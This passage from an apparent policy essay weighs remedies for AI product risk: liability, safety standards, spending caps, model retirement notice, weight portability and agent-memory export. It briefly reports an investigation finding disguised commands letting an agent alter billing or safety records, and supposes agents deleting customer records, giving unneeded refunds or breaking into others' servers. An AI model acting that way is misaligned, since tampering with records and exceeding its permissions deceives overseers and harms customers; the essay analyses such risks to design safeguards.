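Liability is the only one of these that directly makes a seller count harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a firm that expected to pay for all the damage would buy the $1 million safeguard. If victims recovered only 30 per cent of their losses on average, the safeguard would save the firm $750,000, so the firm wouldn't buy it. Victims would have to recover 40 per cent for the safeguard to cover its cost. Liability also weakens when the damage exceeds the firm's resources. A firm worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, even if it causes a $500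 billion disaster.

Liability can also discourage openness. METR's investigators acknowledged that their report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in after an incident. Courts or legislatures could reduce this problem by penalizing firms less if they report incidents promptly and more if they hide them.

Regulators could instead require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, this never reduces investment in safety, but a very strict rule can drive the seller out of the market or lead businesses to stop using AI. Subsidies for safety training avoid that problem, but the public pays for them. Spence's argument explains why the right standard is hard to find: a regulator would need to know what safety is worth to the average customer, which can't be inferred from prices. For AI, the regulator would also have to estimate the harm to everyone else.

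Token audits would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face attack. But the disguised commands METR found suggest requiring that any record used for billing or safety be stored where the agent can't alter it.

A spending cap limits the time an agent has to do damage. But an agent could delete a company's customer records with a 300-token command, which would cost about 1.2 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. Limits on what an agent may open, send or delete would protect the company better. A cap can also cause harm if it stops a self-maintaining program halfway through a security repair. The customer could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for finishing or reversing a change.

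Retirement commitments would help the hospital described above. With six months' notice, it could spend three months testing the replacement and have three left to fix any problems. Keeping a retired model's weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, would also let investigators run the model again if an accident was discovered later.

Some of these remedies conflict. A promise to keep a model available for two years makes it harder to withdraw the model if the seller discovers a dangerous fault after six months. OpenAI's exception for safety deals with this, but a seller that alone interprets such an exception could also use it to retire models for other reasons. Requiring the seller to publish the fault, or to show it to an independent evaluator if publication would help attackers, would make the exception harder to abuse.

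Letting customers move a model's weights to their own computers makes it harder for the seller to correct faults centrally. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model, and 400 of them run their tuned versions on their own machines. If the seller finds a fault that lets attackers extract private records, it can fix the model within a day for the 600 companies it hosts. The other 400 have to hear about the fault, then test and install the fix themselves. If a quarter never do, 100 faulty systems stay in use. The seller also can't stop a job running on any of the 400 companies' machines.

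Moving an agent's memories to another seller raises the same problem. If the shop whose agent gives unnecessary refunds exports the agent's notes to a rival's agent, the new agent may give them too, and any later correction by the first seller would come too late. Rules such as the European Union's Data Act, which help customers take their data elsewhere, could reduce this risk by requiring exported notes to include the source and date of each one. The new seller could then find and remove notes that came from a known fault.

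How much portability to allow should depend on what the system can do. Mistakes by Airbnb's tuned model for summarising support cases would mostly affect Airbnb and its customers, so the company has good reason to fix them. If a model can break into other companies' servers, its faults may harm others before they harm its owner. There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping such a model where someone can stop it, provided that the seller isn't the only one allowed to inspect it.
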